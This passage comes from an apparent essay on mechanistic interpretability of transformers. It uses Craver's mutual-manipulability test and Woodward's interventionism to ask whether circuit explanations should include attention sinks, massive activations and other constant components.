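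Craver and Kaplan (2020), in *Are More Details Better?*, defend a version of this view for mechanistic explanations. They argue that adding detail does not always improve an explanation. In their view, a complete explanation of why one outcome occurred rather than another includes all the factors relevant to that difference and nothing else. By that standard, adding every sink and outlier dimension to a circuit diagram would make it longer but not more complete.

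An explanation that leaves housekeeping out can still make new predictions, as the name circuit shows. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model identifies the wrong name by its repetition, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence that mentioned the right name again, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%. Their account of the circuit doesn't mention sinks, but they used it to correctly predict a failure outside the sentences used to find the circuit. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit.

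However, a condition that is the same in both cases can still determine whether there is a difference to explain. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two inputs to a part of the network, and let $h$ be a constant. If the output is $f(x)+h$, the constant cancels out of the comparison. If the output is $h\,f(x)$, the constant sets the size of the difference. If the output depends on whether $x$ exceeds $h$, the constant can remove the difference. In the simplified bracket head, scores of 3 and 8 give outputs of 8% and 93% when $b$ is 10. When $b$ is 0 or 20, the two outputs differ by less than 0.1 percentage points.

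The same applies to familiar parts of a transformer. A fixed vector added just before the logits, with the normalization divisor held constant, is a case of $f(x)+h$. The divisor is a case of multiplication, and the learned sink in the bracket counter is a threshold. A researcher can omit the added vector without comment, but for the other two, the explanation has to give the constant's value, or at least the range in which the explanation holds.

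James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) allows such conditions to count as causes. In Woodward's account, an explanation shows how the outcome would change if we intervened on its causes. Removing the oxygen would have prevented the fire, so oxygen is a cause even when it is uninteresting for a particular question. Changing $b$ would likewise change the model's answer. The argument for leaving out constant parts therefore depends on the question asked, and it does not show that they have no causal role.

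Whether a part stays constant between prompts is also a poor guide to whether it is housekeeping. In another of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Each pair of test prompts uses the same variable name and differs only in the type. Because the name doesn't change, patching between the two prompts would miss the part of the circuit that copies it to the end of the text. The name is clearly content, so a researcher who omits whatever stays constant will omit some of the task's own steps.

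### The argument for inclusion

Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) proposes a test, mutual manipulability, to separate the components of a mechanism from its background conditions. A part is a component if changing its activity changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part's activity. Stopping a person's heart would prevent them from doing a crossword, but starting a crossword hardly changes the heart's activity. The heart is therefore a background condition for solving crosswords, while the brain areas that retrieve words are components.

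By this test, the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B are background conditions for most tasks. The model depends on them, but they hardly change with the text. The broadcast sinks in DINOv2 are similar.

The sink in the bracket counter is a component. Changing $b$ would change which lists the model treats as nested, and switching from a flat list to a nested one moves most of head 80's attention off the sink. The second half of the test concerns activity, which here is the share of attention that the sink takes. That share varies with the input even though $b$, like every trained weight, is fixed while the model runs.

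The same reasoning applies to heads that switch between active and dormant. One head in Llama 2 7B, for example, is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Its attention to its sink is therefore part of explaining how the model handles the two kinds of text differently, even though the sink token hardly changes.

The control signals in the name task are a less certain case. They cause heads to attend to the sink, so they are part of the mechanism that controls attention. To count as part of name choosing, they would also need to affect the choice and to change when the model has a name to choose. Franco and Crovella report that intervening on the signals found by their method affects performance on the task, but that result does not isolate the signals that control sinks.

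A well-known objection to Craver's test is that nobody can change a behaviour without also changing the parts that produce it. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) argue that intervening on the whole is therefore never separate from intervening on its parts. In practice, the only way to start or stop a task in a transformer is to change the text, which changes almost every activation. A fair test needs two texts that differ only in whether they call for the task, such as a sentence with a repeated name and the same sentence with three different names.

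Choosing those texts means choosing a comparison, which the argument for omission also requires. Once both views use the same comparison, they agree about most of the examples here and differ mainly over parts that never change but whose removal would be disastrous. Under Craver's test, these parts are background conditions, but an explanation that has to hold when they fail may still need to mention them.

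### Stating the contrast, the inputs and what stays fixed

The cases above support the practical rule that an explanation should specify which difference it explains, over which inputs, and which parts it holds fixed at what values. The table applies this rule to those cases.

| Question | What the sink does | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Why does GPT-2 prefer "Mary" to "John"? | The first token is the same either way | Leave it out, but state that it was running |
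| Why is the preference as large as it is? | It limits how much attention the names get | Give its share of the attention |
| Why does the bracket counter close two brackets? | It sets the threshold for "nested" | Include it as a step |
| Why does a model stop repeating a word? | The circuit that forms it breaks down | Include the circuit |

Researchers can test whether a part is safe to leave out. Let $F(x,i)$ be the model's output on input $x$ under intervention $i$, where $i$ can also be no intervention at all. Let $F_{\bar s}(x,i)$ be the output when part $s$ is held at a stored value. The explanation can treat $s$ as fixed if

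$$|F(x,i)-F_{\bar s}(x,i)| \le \tau$$

for every input and intervention that the explanation claims to cover, where $\tau$ is the error that the researcher is willing to accept. The stored value has to come from outside the test, such as from ordinary text. An average taken over the test inputs themselves would already include whatever those inputs did to the part.

This test covers more cases than the completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues. Their criterion also checks whether the omitted parts matter, but it otherwise involves only knocking out parts of the circuit, and it uses only sentences from the same task. Under the new test, a researcher who wants to claim that the name circuit holds for sentences of any kind would have to test it on some that disturb the sink.

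Whether an explanation can leave out massive activations depends on the inputs it covers. On ordinary text, LLaMA2-7B works equally well when their average values replace them, so an explanation limited to such text can treat them as fixed. When the input repeats one word many times, the copies develop massive activations too. An explanation that assumed the usual pattern, with extreme values only at the first token and perhaps a full stop, would predict that the model keeps repeating the word. The model actually stops repeating it, so the explanation has to include the massive activations or exclude such inputs from its claims.

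Under this rule, the researcher chooses the inputs, and a narrow choice can make almost any omission acceptable. This is a reason to prefer explanations that cover more inputs, though a narrow one can still be correct. It would be misleading to present a circuit found on one sentence template, with the sink intact, as the way the model handles names in general.
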